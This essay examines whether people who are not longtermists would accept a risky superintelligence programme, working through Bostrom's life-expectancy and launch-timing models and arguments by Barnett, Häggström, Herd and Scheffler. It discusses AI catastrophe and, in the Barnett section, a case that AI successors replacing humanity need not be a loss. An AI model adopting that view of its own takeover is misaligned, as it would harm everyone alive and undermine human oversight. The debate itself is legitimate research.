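# Public values and large AI risks: whether people who are not longtermists would accept a dangerous AI programme

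## The claim and its premises

Artificial intelligence far more capable than people might one day kill everyone on Earth. It might also cure the diseases and ageing that will otherwise kill everyone now alive. Writers who take both possibilities seriously disagree about how to weigh them. One camp holds that a person with thirty or forty years left should welcome even a dangerous AI programme if success would bring centuries of healthy life. Some in this camp add that most people are not moral philosophers and care mainly about themselves and those they love, so they should find the risk acceptable. The other camp replies that ordinary people would find it horrifying, and that loving your family is a strange reason to let someone risk killing them.

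In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because a roulette player can avoid the danger by putting the gun down. He prefers to compare it to a risky operation for a patient with severe heart disease, who will die without it, though more slowly. About 170,000 people worldwide already die each day without the technology. How well the comparison holds depends on who decides, since a patient accepts the risk only for themselves, whereas a laboratory or government that launches a dangerous AI decides for about eight billion people, many of them young and healthy.

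Whether the bet is good for people is a separate question from whether they think it is, firmly enough to support those who would make it for them. Bostrom's paper addresses the first question, and he warns in a note that his results about self-interest need not match what people say they want.

### Terms

Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, counting everyone's equally. A strict utilitarian with one dose of a medicine would give it to a stranger rather than her own son if the stranger would gain slightly more from it. Few parents would do that, so it is safe to say that most people are not utilitarians in this sense.

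Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future, including on people not yet born, are a key moral priority of our time. Someone who holds it might fund defences against a pandemic that could end humanity before funding malaria nets, because such a pandemic would also prevent every later generation from existing. The philosopher William MacAskill, in a reply to Scott Alexander's *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022), distinguishes this from strong longtermism, the view that protecting future generations is *the* key priority. It may well be true that hardly anyone holds the strong view, but that doesn't tell us how many people hold something like the weaker one.

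A person-affecting view holds that outcomes matter only through their effects on particular people. An impersonal view holds that possible future people count too, so extinction is bad partly because it prevents them from existing. Suppose a virus left everyone infertile and did no other harm. Everyone now alive would have a long and comfortable life, and nobody would come after them. On an impersonal view this would be about as bad as anything could be, but on a person-affecting view it would be bad only to the extent that it made life worse for people who wanted children or cared about what came next.

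In the models discussed here, "particular people" means people alive now. Bostrom (2003) gives a reason for this restriction in a footnote to *Astronomical Waste*. Any decision with large effects on the future also changes which sperm fertilises which egg, so two policies lead to two different sets of future people. A person born under one policy cannot complain that the other would have treated her better, since she would not have existed. The view is not selfish, because a person-affecting utilitarian counts all eight billion living people equally.

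Aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most tasks at or above human level and does what people intend or what is good for them. If a doctor asked it to cure Alzheimer's disease, it would look for a cure without seizing hospitals to run its trials. Superintelligence is AI far above human level. Bostrom does not draw an exact line between AGI and superintelligence because, he says, his argument does not depend on it.

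The catastrophe probability is the chance that launching AI of this power kills everyone, or nearly everyone. At 10%, there is a one-in-ten chance of losing eight billion people, which averages out at 800 million deaths. Bostrom adds that the figure could equally stand for the share of humanity expected to die, so he counts a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of one person in ten. It is not at all obvious that most people would treat these as the same proposal. A risk threshold is the highest catastrophe probability at which a person, or a model of a person, would still choose to go ahead. Someone with a threshold of 5% supports a launch at 3% and opposes one at 10%.

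### How the claim developed

The argument that existing people have a special interest in speed goes back at least to *Astronomical Waste*. In it, Bostrom estimated that if humanity could one day settle the surrounding galaxies, every second of delay forgoes more than ten trillion potential human lives. That is his most conservative estimate, which counts only biological humans. He still concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, because extinction would forfeit that whole future, while a delay would forfeit only a small part of it. Galaxies last for billions of years, and one per cent of one billion years is ten million years, so a utilitarian who counts possible people should accept a delay of more than ten million years to cut the risk of failure by one percentage point.

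He then asked what changes if only existing people count. If none of them will live to enjoy the distant future, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive in 2003, or some 240 billion years in all. Bostrom thought this would be a very large disaster, but in the same broad range as world poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would no longer outrank every other concern. But technology might extend lives enough for some people to reach that future. Forecasts of technology have such a poor record, he argued, that it would be overconfident to put the chance below, say, 1%. Given that chance, it matters to living people that the technology arrives before they die, so they have to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe.

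Bostrom did not claim in 2003 that this balance favours speed. He also left open whether "mixed" views, which combine utilitarian concerns with others, lead to one of these conclusions, writing that it depends on what the other concerns are. Mixed views matter most for public opinion because nearly everyone holds one.

The next step came from people who wanted more caution about AI. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, complained in 2022 that advocates of work on AI risk were opening with the moral standing of people in the year 30,000 when they didn't need to. He cited a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and 50% by 2052. He argued that if such an AI went wrong, it would kill "you and everyone you know", and that people could care about this without accepting a controversial philosophy.

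Alexander also argued that longtermists and thoughtful short-termists seldom disagree in practice, and he gave an example to show how contrived a disagreement would have to be. The choice is between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and removing a 1% chance of a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people then alive. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives, so a short-termist is indifferent. A longtermist prefers to remove the risk of war, because the war would also prevent future generations from being born.

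His example doesn't carry over to AI, though, because nuclear war and pandemics benefit nobody, while a dangerous AI programme could benefit people alive today. MacAskill pointed out in his reply that if campaigners persuade people who are not longtermists that AI will be enormously powerful, some of them will notice how good aligned AI could be for their own generation, judge the risk small by comparison, and push for faster development. He thought this view was already common in Silicon Valley. More generally, he worried about promoting a means instead of the goal behind it. For example, people who give up beef for their health may eat more chicken instead, which does little for animals.

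Seth Herd (2024), who works on AI alignment, restated Alexander's advice with a blunter premise in *Humanity isn't remotely longtermist*. He wrote that people barely care about possibilities even twenty years away and are "happily non-utilitarian and non-longtermist", so arguments for AI safety should concentrate on the near term. In his experience, many people who say that AI would not kill humans turn out later in the conversation to mean that they do not expect human-level AI in their lifetimes. He supports the premise mostly by appealing to what is obvious from talking to people and watching politics. He mentions studies of how steeply people discount the future but discusses none of them.

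Herd wrote that utilitarianism clearly implies longtermism. One commenter on Herd's post objected that this holds only at a low or zero discount rate, the rate at which a benefit loses weight for each year one must wait for it. At 3% a year, a life a century from now counts for about a nineteenth of a life today, and the far future counts for almost nothing. Herd replied that someone who discounts people in this way no longer cares about everyone equally, and so is not a utilitarian in the usual sense. Herd is right on the definition given above. Another comment distinguished caring less about later people from doubting that they will exist to receive the benefit. Both attitudes lead to much the same behaviour, so it is hard to infer people's values from a government's short planning horizon.

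Those who favour speed start from the same picture of what people care about. The AI essayist Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that faster development serves the interests of living people unless the risk is high. In Bostrom's simplest 2026 model, launching is the better choice whenever the probability of catastrophe is below 97%. Bostrom himself is more guarded. He explains in a preface that he left out the impersonal analysis to save space, and that an overall verdict on timing would have to include other important factors.

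Alexander and Herd use the public's lack of longtermism to argue for caution, but Barnett uses much the same premise to argue for acceleration. They differ because they compare an AI catastrophe with different things. Alexander compares dying in one with not dying in one, whereas Barnett compares it with dying of old age while a cure is delayed. A woman who cares only about the next fifty years could side with either of them. Her choice would depend on how likely she thinks the catastrophe is, how much risk she would accept, and how much safer a delay would make the launch, none of which follows from her not being a longtermist.

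The mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that such a person would compare the odds at all. In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, he predicts that the average person, offered a chance to live to 1,000 in exchange for some risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030, would reject the deal without considering it, even at a risk of 1%. He cites no survey. He and Herd are both guessing what people would say, and their guesses could be tested.

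### The four premises

The inference from "most people are not longtermists" to "most people would accept a dangerous AI programme" requires four premises. Each could be false while the others are true.

1. *Most people give little weight to the far future, or to extinction as such.* "As such" means apart from the deaths of the people alive at the time. This is a claim about psychology, and the evidence for it has to come from surveys and from experiments in which people compare outcomes, such as the death of almost everyone and the death of everyone. There is a lot of room between indifference and longtermism. MacAskill cites message tests by the research group Rethink Priorities on the educated public, in which one of the three most successful messages called for a good future for the children of our grandchildren. A person can agree with that, never think about the year 30,000, and still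 mind very much if the human story stops in 2030.

2. *Those values, together with the facts, favour accepting a large risk.* Formal models bear on this, and so does moral argument. The models usually count in QALYs, or quality-adjusted life years: a year of life weighted by how good it is, so that a year at half of full quality counts as 0.5. Their results depend on risk aversion, the preference for a safer option over a gamble with a higher expected value. Someone who prefers a sure 40 years of life to a coin toss between immediate death and 100 years is risk averse, since the toss is worth 50 years on average. Moral argument has to deal with imposed risk, meaning risk that people bear without having chosen it, as the neighbours of a chemical plant do. Häggström thinks that nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he objects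 that Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent at all.

3. *People want the prize and believe that AI can deliver it.* Both halves have to hold. A large gain in lifespan cannot tempt someone who does not want it, or who thinks it a fantasy. Surveys on life extension bear on the wish, as do studies of the risks patients will run for longer or healthier lives, while polls about AI bear on the belief. Herd supplies an awkward anecdote for the accelerationist side. When he describes dramatic gains in healthy lifespan, people question how much longer they would want to live. Only the old never raise this doubt, and they are the least likely to survive until the treatments exist.

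4. *People's support for policy follows from such reasoning.* The policy at issue is a risky AI programme, meaning a public or private effort to build very powerful AI that its backers or critics think carries a real chance of catastrophe. Polls can measure support for one, and experiments can test whether support moves when people learn about the risks or the benefits. Both record stated preferences, what people say they want when asked, and these can differ from revealed preferences, what their behaviour suggests they want. A smoker may tell an interviewer that he hopes to reach 100. Bostrom lists several reasons why stated views on AI might depart from self-interest. People may misjudge the risk or their own interests, give the answer that sounds respectable, or care about future generations after all. They may also care about particular others: an old man with a beloved grandchild may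 want a slower timetable than his own prospects would recommend. If that is why he says no to a pollster, he has not made a mistake about what he wants.

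## What a calculation of life expectancy recommends

The second premise is that ordinary values, together with the facts, favour accepting a large risk. Bostrom's 2026 paper works this out at length for people now alive, using mathematics simple enough to check and rerun with other inputs. Its most striking figure, a risk threshold of 97%, depends heavily on a few of the inputs.

### Launching now or never

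In the simplest model, the only options are to launch superintelligence today or never to launch it. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, which Bostrom gets by subtracting the median age of the world's population (a little over 30) from global life expectancy at birth (about 73) and rounding. He assumes that with superintelligence, medicine would hold everyone's chance of dying at about 0.07% a year, the level of healthy people aged 20 to 25 in rich countries. At that constant risk, a person would live about another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

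If the catastrophe probability is x, launching gives an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years of life and not launching gives 40. Launching is better if x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1%. Bostrom also considers a case in which AI adds only 20 years, which lowers the threshold to 1 − 40/60, or 33.3%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, the threshold would be 66.7%.

In each case, the threshold depends only on how much someone values success relative to carrying on without AI. If success is worth R times as much to her, launching is the better bet at any risk below 1 − 1/R. This threshold is 97% when R is 35, 33% when R is 1.5, and only 9% when R is 1.1. So a particular person's threshold depends on how much better than her present prospects she thinks success would be, after allowing for how long she must wait for the benefits and how likely she is to get them.

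### Impatience and doubt

If someone discounts the future at 3% a year and has a chance m of dying each year, her remaining life is worth 1/(m + 0.03) discounted years. An ordinary life, with m at 1/40, is worth 18.2 discounted years, and the 1,400-year life is worth only 32.6. The longer life is 35 times as long but worth less than twice as much, so the threshold falls from 97% to 44%. The 44% does not appear in Bostrom's paper, but it follows from his inputs and fits his results. In his model, with a 3% discount rate and no prospect of safer AI, launching immediately is best at a risk of 20%, and never launching is best at 50%.

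She may also doubt that a safe AI would deliver the treatment, or that she would receive it. Suppose she thinks she has a 30% chance of receiving it and expects an ordinary lifespan otherwise. Without discounting, this makes little difference, because 30% of 1,400 years is still 420 years. With discounting, success is worth an average of 22.5 discounted years, compared with 18.2 for carrying on, so her threshold is 19%.

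Even that figure is somewhat high for a typical person. A constant death rate means that many people die soon while a few live for another century, and discounting reduces the value of those late years. Someone who expects to live for exactly 40 more years has 23.3 discounted years to lose, which lowers her threshold to 11%.

| What the person assumes | Risk threshold |
|---|---|
| AI gives 1,400 years, no discounting | 97% |
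| The same, but only a 30% chance that safe AI delivers it | 91% |
| AI gives 1,400 years, discounted at 3% | 44% |
| AI gives 60 years in place of 40, no discounting | 33% |
| AI gives 1,400 years, discounted at 3%, 30% chance of delivery | 19% |
| The same, with exactly 40 years left without AI | 11% |

The first and fourth rows come from Bostrom, and the others are calculated from his inputs. Everyone in the table cares only about her own years of life, so none of them is a longtermist, but their thresholds still differ by a factor of nine.

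### Launching now or later

A choice between now and never is unrealistic, because a launch can also wait until the technology is safer. Bostrom's second model lets the launch happen at any time t. People die at an annual rate m0 before the launch, which he sets at 1/40, and at a rate m1 after a successful one, which he sets at 1/1,400. The catastrophe probability starts at p0 and falls at a continuous rate k as safety research advances, so a launch at time t carries a risk of p0·e^(−kt). The average person's remaining years are then:

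E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p0·e^(−k·t))/m1

The first term counts the years people live while they wait. The second is the chance of surviving the wait, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times 1,400 years.

To find the best moment, compare launching today with waiting slightly longer. If P is the current risk, waiting has a cost of m0(1 − P), because people who die in the meantime lose a life that they would probably have had. It also brings a gain of kP, because the launch becomes safer, and a small further gain of m1, because people live through the waiting time itself. The cost and the gains balance when

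P = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + k).

Waiting is better when the risk is above this threshold, and launching is better when it is below. If risk falls by 10% a year, k is 0.105 and the threshold is 18.6%. A risk that starts at 50% takes 9.4 years to fall that far, which matches the figure in Bostrom's table. The thresholds below follow from his formula, and the waiting times are his own figures.

| Fall in risk per year | Launch once risk is below | Best wait from 20% | Best wait from 50% | Best wait from 80% |
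|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The top row reproduces the 97% from the simple model. If AI will never get any safer, k is zero and waiting has no benefit, so the only real alternative to launching now is never launching. The 19% is the threshold for someone who can wait and expects to gain by it. If the risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, never launching gives 40 years of life on average, launching today gives 700, and waiting 9.4 years gives about 910, even after counting those who die in the meantime. Launching today therefore loses more than 200 years of life per person compared with waiting. Quoting the 97% as a risk that people should accept now assumes that waiting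 achieves nothing.

Without discounting, very fast and very slow progress on safety both favour short waits. When progress is very fast, the risk soon becomes low enough to launch. When it is very slow, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls. Discounting lengthens the waits because it reduces the value of the centuries of life that people are waiting for. A discount rate of 3% a year raises the best wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the same discount rate changes the best choice from launching at once to waiting 29 years. If the risk falls by 0.1% a year, the best wait is 142 years, and everyone whose interests the model counts would in reality be dead by then.

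That last result is possible only because Bostrom gives everyone the same death rate at every age. He chose 2.5% a year so that people would have 40 years left on average. Among eight billion people, that rate would mean 200 million deaths in the first year, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the population. Real people with 40 years left mostly die near the end of those years, and in rich countries the death rate reaches 2.5% at about age 70.

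This doesn't affect the simple model, which uses only the average. The timing model is more sensitive, because the harm from waiting depends on how many people die during the wait. With a death rate of 0.8%, and risk falling by 10% a year, the bar drops from 19% to about 6%. If the risk starts at 50%, the best wait roughly doubles to almost 20 years, or somewhat less after allowing for the ageing of today's population. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers, and his general pattern still holds. But his description of the typical delay as "a single-digit number of years" depends a good deal on treating the average person as though she were 70.

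### Better lives and diminishing returns

People might want superintelligence for more than extra years of life. With a 3% discount rate and a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait would shorten from 11.3 years to 6.7 if life after a successful launch were twice as good as life now. Discounting makes a person more willing to wait if she expects only extra years of the same quality, because those years come late in any case. If she expects life to become much better as soon as AI succeeds, discounting can instead make her prefer an earlier launch.

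In Bostrom's formula, even an infinitely good outcome raises the acceptable risk only to (m0 + 0.03)/(m0 + 0.03 + k), which is 34% with these inputs. Someone facing a 50% risk would still do better to wait between three and four years. The size of the prize stops mattering because she wants above all to be alive to receive it, and a year of safety research raises her chance of that by more than the risk of dying during the year lowers it.

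Bostrom also allows for the possibility that people value their thousandth year less than their fiftieth. He uses a standard formula in which a life of x discounted, quality-adjusted years has a value proportional to x^(1−γ), where γ measures risk aversion. When γ is zero, twice as many of these years are worth twice as much, and higher values make the extra years count for less. He takes a typical value of 0.26, and a range of 0.15 to 0.35, from studies in health economics. In the case above, where life becomes twice as good, a γ of 0.26 lengthens the best wait from 6.7 to 8.4 years, and the launch then goes ahead at a risk of 20.6%. In the simple now-or-never model without discounting, the same γ would lower the threshold only from 97% to 93%.

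Bostrom concludes that even substantial risk aversion doesn't change the overall picture. That follows from the figure he uses, a γ of 0.26, but someone with that γ would accept up to a 40% chance of dying today in exchange for doubling her remaining lifespan. Bostrom himself remarks that few people would take such a bet on a coin toss. If they would also refuse it at a 20% or 10% chance of death, people are much more cautious about their lives than his formula allows.

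A more radical departure is what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, on which dying before about seventy is bad but living well beyond it is not much better. This would make success less valuable and the best delay considerably longer. The young would have more to lose from an early launch, since it could kill them before they reach seventy. Bostrom thinks people who hold this view confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it, and that people restored to youthful health would find plenty to live for. He may well be right about what would be good for them, but people who hold the view today will still use it to judge the gamble.

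### A pause once the system exists

The models so far assume, falsely, that safety improves at a steady pace and that AGI could be launched today. Bostrom's more elaborate version drops both assumptions. Before AGI exists, researchers can only study weaker systems. Once it exists, they can experiment on it and use it to help with safety research, so he expects rapid progress that soon slows.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk of catastrophe falls by 5% a year until it arrives. The risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for three to four months, at 25% for the following year, and at 5% or less after that. If the risk starts at 50%, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years once AGI exists, which is exactly as long as the rapid progress lasts. By these rates the risk would be about 39% when AGI arrived and 20% at launch. If the decision-maker could also hurry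 through the first five years, the best plan, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", would be to reach AGI at once, pause for the same 1.3 years and launch at a risk of about 26%.

In another version, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and safety tests are added. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its actual risk, so one with a 20% chance of killing everyone would pass each test four times out of five. In the same scenario, testing delays the average launch from 1.3 to 3.2 years after AGI arrives and lowers the average risk from 20.2% to 17.3%.

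He thinks the least troublesome way to pause would be for the leading developer to use up its lead on extra precautions. A government moratorium could, for example, push the work into military programmes or never end. But he thinks the leader is only a few months ahead, so a pause of more than a year would need competitors or governments to cooperate.

Progress against ageing that didn't depend on launching AGI would favour a longer pause. If death rates fell to the 1-in-1,400 level once AGI was available but before it was launched, the best pause in this scenario would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years. Bostrom adds that if people were confident that the rate of ageing would drop by 90% within five years, it might make sense to delay AGI for 50 years, since most of them could expect to live to see it. Anyone who expects ordinary medicine or narrower AI systems to bring such advances has less reason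 to accept the risk of launching AGI sooner.

### Who gains from speed

Individuals can differ greatly from the average. Suppose a superintelligence could be launched in two years with a 2% chance of catastrophe, or in twenty years with a 1% chance. A woman has a 4% chance of dying of something else in the eighteen years between. If she cares only about being alive after a successful launch, she should prefer the early date, which gives her a 98% chance of that, over the late one, which gives her 95% (0.96 × 0.99). The same is true of anyone whose risk of dying in those eighteen years exceeds about 1%, which includes practically every adult.

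The 4% is about right for someone in their early thirties in a rich country. As a rule of thumb, adult death rates double every eight years of age. The rough figures below apply that rule to a death rate of 0.07% at age 30. They also cover a second case, in which the delay cuts the risk from 20% to 10%.

| Age at the earlier date | Chance of dying in the next 18 years | Alive after early launch at 2% | Alive after late launch at 1% | Alive after early launch at 20% | Alive after late launch at 10% |
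|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3% | 98% | 96% | 80% | 87% |
| 50 | 16% | 98% | 83% | 80% | 76% |
| 70 | 62% | 98% | 37% | 80% | 34% |

When the initial risk is small, halving it does not make up for eighteen more years of ordinary mortality for anyone in the table. When the risk is 20%, people younger than their mid-forties do better by waiting, and older people do better with the early launch. Half the world's population is in its early thirties or younger, so on purely selfish grounds most people would probably gain from waiting at that level of risk.

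The formula for the launch bar gives very different results for the sick and the healthy. If risk falls by 10% a year, a patient with a life expectancy of two years should favour launching at any risk below about 82%. A healthy 22-year-old already has the death rate that Bostrom expects AI to provide, so m0 − m1 is zero and so is her bar. To live longest, she should wait as long as she stays this healthy and AI keeps getting safer. She would have a reason to hurry only if she also expected life to become better.

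Like age and sickness, poverty and misery favour an earlier launch, because people with a poor quality of life have less to lose and more to gain. Bostrom therefore concludes that on a prioritarian view, which gives extra weight to benefits for those who are worse off, the launch should come sooner than the average person's interests suggest. Concern for family may lead younger people to want a faster timetable, for their parents' sake, and grandparents to want a slower one. He guesses that these effects roughly cancel out.

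In a footnote he raises the opposite worry, that control of a launch may always rest with people who are neither very old nor very sick. They would have good selfish reasons to wait for decades, and by then others of the same age, with the same reasons, would have taken their place.

### Counting civilisation instead of people

Other models give much lower figures because they count different losses. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), Binder weighs the danger of launching superintelligence against the danger that something else destroys humanity first. According to Bostrom, the result is that the best time to launch is when the proportional gain in safety from waiting has fallen to the level of the background risk.

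Binder's model amounts to Bostrom's formula with one input changed. The background risk is the yearly chance that humanity dies out, rather than the chance that a person dies. If humanity's chance of dying out is 0.1% a year and AI risk falls by 10% a year, the threshold is 0.001/(0.001 + 0.105), or about 1%, compared with Bostrom's 19%. Bostrom's is higher because he counts every death from old age before the launch as the loss of a possible 1,400 years of life, while Binder's model counts no loss from these deaths, since humanity continues.

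An earlier model on the blog of the charity evaluator GiveWell has a similar structure. It estimates how much extra AI risk, caused by AI arriving sooner, would cancel out the benefit of fewer years exposed to other dangers. The inputs came from a conference of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where the median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19%, including 5 percentage points from AI. If the other 14 points are spread evenly over the 85 years from 2015, each year carries about 0.16 of a point. Getting AI ten years sooner would then be worth it only if the hurry raised the AI risk from 5% to no more than about 6.6%. Even this limit favours speed, because it assumes that safe AI would make all the other dangers negligible.

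In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Chad Jones considers a utilitarian planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If AI also lowers death rates, the planner can tolerate far more total risk.

An example with round numbers (not Jones's) shows why. Suppose a year of life at today's standard is worth 5 units, and AI makes everyone a hundred times richer. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, a year is then worth 9.6 units, and the highest acceptable risk is 48%. If well-being instead levels off, following the formula 6 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's, a year is worth only 5.99 units, and the highest acceptable risk is 16.5%. The two curves start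 at the same height and with the same slope. On the second, even unlimited wealth would raise the highest acceptable risk to no more than 16.7%, but if AI also doubled the length of everyone's life, it would rise to 58%.

Extra years of life matter so much in these models because they multiply the value of everything else, whereas extra money soon adds little to well-being. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends mainly on longevity. Someone who expects AI to bring cheap goods and rapid economic growth, but an ordinary lifespan, has much less reason to risk her life for it.

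### From thresholds to preferences

All of these calculations use assumptions about what a person values to derive what she should choose. They cannot show what people actually prefer, and it is risky to infer people's values from their choices. Suppose Häggström is right that the average person would refuse the deal even at a 1% risk. In the simple model, a person who refuses must value success at no more than 1.01 times her present prospects. She might refuse because she doesn't want the extra centuries, doesn't believe in them, or objects to gambling with other people's lives, which the model leaves out. What would change her mind depends on which of these reasons she has.

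The models' recommendations are also sensitive to small departures from self-interest. If the risk again starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, with Bostrom's original death rates, a person who wants only to maximise her own expected lifespan launches after 9.4 years, at a risk of 18.6%. If she would give up a tenth of that lifespan to make humanity's survival likelier, she could wait about 19.6 years, and the risk at launch would be 6.3%. She would still be far from a longtermist, but the probability of catastrophe she accepts would be only about a third as high.

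## Whether ordinary values lead to accepting the gamble

A life expectancy calculation can guide people only if it counts what they care about. Matthew Barnett thinks it roughly does for most people. His 2025 argument has one part for utilitarians and another for people alive today, and the two parts appeal to different values.

### Barnett's case for speed

Barnett starts from the case that effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good, usually make for delaying AI. They accept Bostrom's 2003 conclusion that even a small reduction in the risk of extinction is worth a long delay, and argue that AI should be delayed to give researchers time to make it safer.

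Barnett objects that this reasoning suits an asteroid better than an AI. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave no civilisation behind, whereas an AI that did so might go on to settle many galaxies. If the AIs living there had good lives, a utilitarian who counts all well-being equally would have no reason to call that future a waste. Barnett compares AIs replacing humans to the way each human generation dies and is replaced by the next. He concludes that advocates of delay are mostly attached to the human species as a category, which is not a utilitarian concern.

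Barnett allows that a utilitarian could still favour delay by arguing that AIs would lack consciousness, suffer, or pursue goals of little value, but he complains that advocates rarely argue for any of this in detail. When a reader objected that equal worth is itself a strong claim, he replied that an AI civilisation could be far better or far worse than ours, so we should suspend judgement. But with so much at stake, the utilitarian case for delay disappears only if those possibilities balance almost exactly. Suppose a utilitarian expects AI successors to achieve 90% as much as humans would over a billion years. Cutting the chance of a takeover by one percentage point then saves 0.1% of the total, which would justify waiting a million years. If she expects them to achieve more than humans would, she has no such reason to wait.

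In the second part, Barnett agrees that an AI takeover that killed everyone would be a disaster for the people it killed, whatever came afterwards. But an AI powerful enough to do that could almost certainly also transform medicine, so a delay would deprive many people now alive of their chance of a cure. He thinks they should prefer speed unless they are unusually risk averse or think extinction very likely, say above 50%. If the risk is below about 15%, he considers acceleration the more pragmatic personal choice. He doesn't derive either figure. In Bostrom's timing model, a 15% risk is low enough to launch if the risk falls by 10% a year and people die at the rate Bostrom assumes, but it is too high at the actual death rate.

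The two parts of Barnett's argument are in tension, because he first criticises a preference for humans over AI successors from the standpoint of an impartial utilitarian and then relies on people not being impartial. A mother who puts her daughter ahead of a stranger is unlikely to be embarrassed that she also puts humanity ahead of machines. If Barnett is right about utilitarianism, effective altruists lose one argument for delay, but everyone else can still object to extinction because their own species would die out. His conclusion about ordinary people therefore also requires that they don't much mind their species dying out.

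### A century of utopia

Barnett defended that claim in a discussion with a reader who distrusted utilitarianism but still valued humanity's survival. He compared two futures. In the first, everyone alive gets another hundred years in a utopia and then dies painlessly, after which sentient aliens settle the world. In the second, everyone gets two years of brutal misery and a painful death, and entirely new humans replace them. He suspects that most people would choose the first, although humanity goes extinct in it. He offered the comparison as evidence that the survival of the species is nowhere near the main thing people care about, though he did not think it applied directly to AI. He thinks the way people spend their time and money also supports this.

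He is probably right about what people would choose, but their choice would show only that they wouldn't make a very large sacrifice for the species. Someone who would give up ten of the hundred good years so that humanity could continue after her would still choose the first future. Yet in Bostrom's standard case, a person who would give up a tenth of her expected lifespan for the same reason would launch at a risk of about 6% instead of 19%.

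The second future is also a poor example of human survival. The new humans are nobody's grandchildren, and Barnett does not say that they inherit anything from us. A person who hopes that her family or her country will carry on gets neither, so rejecting this future shows only that she doesn't value human biology above everything else. And the utopia in the first future is certain, whereas launching a dangerous AI might kill people straight away, before they see any utopia. A better test would ask people to choose between a hundred good years followed by extinction and ninety good years followed by the lives of their descendants, then vary the ninety until they changed their minds.

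### What people want and what is good for them

A critic on LessWrong, a forum where many AI researchers write, raised a related objection to Bostrom's paper. He pointed out that ordinary people have preferences that a count of QALYs leaves out, such as wanting their children to be happy, wanting the world not to end, and wanting to live in a world they understand. He thought the calculation had "close to zero relevance for policy", but he expected people to quote the paper in support of acceleration. Bostrom replied that the person-affecting stance is not his overall view. He thinks it may be one component of a more plausible view, like a party in a parliament, so its implications are worth working out. He also thought AI could help people understand the world by explaining it to them, and noted that most people already use devices they don't understand.

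Another critic complained that the paper's subtitle, which refers to considerations for existing people, was misleading because people alive today care about more than just each other. The critic was confident that practically any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died, though it would be no loss on Bostrom's measure.

Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on amenities for the current population than on nuclear waste or the climate, and often leave large debts to later generations. He claimed only that "benefit existing citizens" describes governments less badly than "benefit all possible future people", not that they follow any one moral theory. Barnett agreed, citing falling birth rates and rising carbon emissions. He granted that most people have some concern for humanity's future but doubted that it outweighed their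 interest in avoiding Alzheimer's disease or keeping their parents alive.

This behaviour is good evidence that people aren't longtermists but weak evidence that they would accept extinction. A couple who decide against a third child can count on other people to have children, so they are not deciding whether humanity continues. A man who drives to work knows that the climate would be no different if he walked. The infertility case is a better guide because nobody in it can rely on anyone else. But many people alive want children or grandchildren, and the last generation would grow old with nobody to look after it, so a politician who called the infertility a catastrophe might be thinking only of his living constituents. Even if he meant the end of humanity, we would not know how many years of life he would trade to prevent it.

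The same critic asked what Bostrom's reasoning would have recommended to earlier generations. In the critic's example, an alchemist has a potion that might kill everyone. If it doesn't, it has a 1% chance of giving them all 1,400 years of life, and otherwise leaves them with their usual 40. Survivors would live 54 years on average, so people who wanted only to maximise their life expectancy should accept a 25% risk of extinction. If four generations in a row had taken that bet, humanity would have had about a one in three chance of surviving. With a discount rate of 3%, however, the acceptable risk falls below 1%. The objection is therefore much stronger against the undiscounted model than against the more realistic one.

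Someone could admit that people have these other preferences and still urge a launch, because they think people are confused about what they really want. Häggström considers this a kind of paternalism. He doesn't always oppose paternalism, but he will not accept it as a reason to expose people to a 95% risk of death for the sake of longer lives. He also accuses Bostrom of preparing an excuse, since Bostrom can tell anyone who finds his conclusions reckless that he was only tracing the implications of one moral view. The accusation has some merit, because the abstract of Bostrom's paper compares superintelligence to surgery before it mentions the person-affecting stance. But Bostrom also states plainly that his discussion does not by itself imply any particular policy.

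### Work for people who will never exist

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that people have a stake in humanity's survival even if they think only about their own lives. He asks readers to imagine living to a normal age while knowing that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He expects that most people would be appalled and that many would lose heart in what they were doing. A cancer researcher, for example, might see little point in work that would take decades to help anyone. He expects much the same loss of purpose if everyone became infertile, as in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, even though nobody would die early. He concludes that in some respects the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival, since we might find it much harder to live with knowing that nobody would come after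 us than with knowing that we will die.

This is a conjecture about how people would react, and Scheffler supports it by asking readers to examine their own reactions. Harry Frankfurt, in a commentary in the same book, replied that much would still matter, because people value many things without thinking of posterity.

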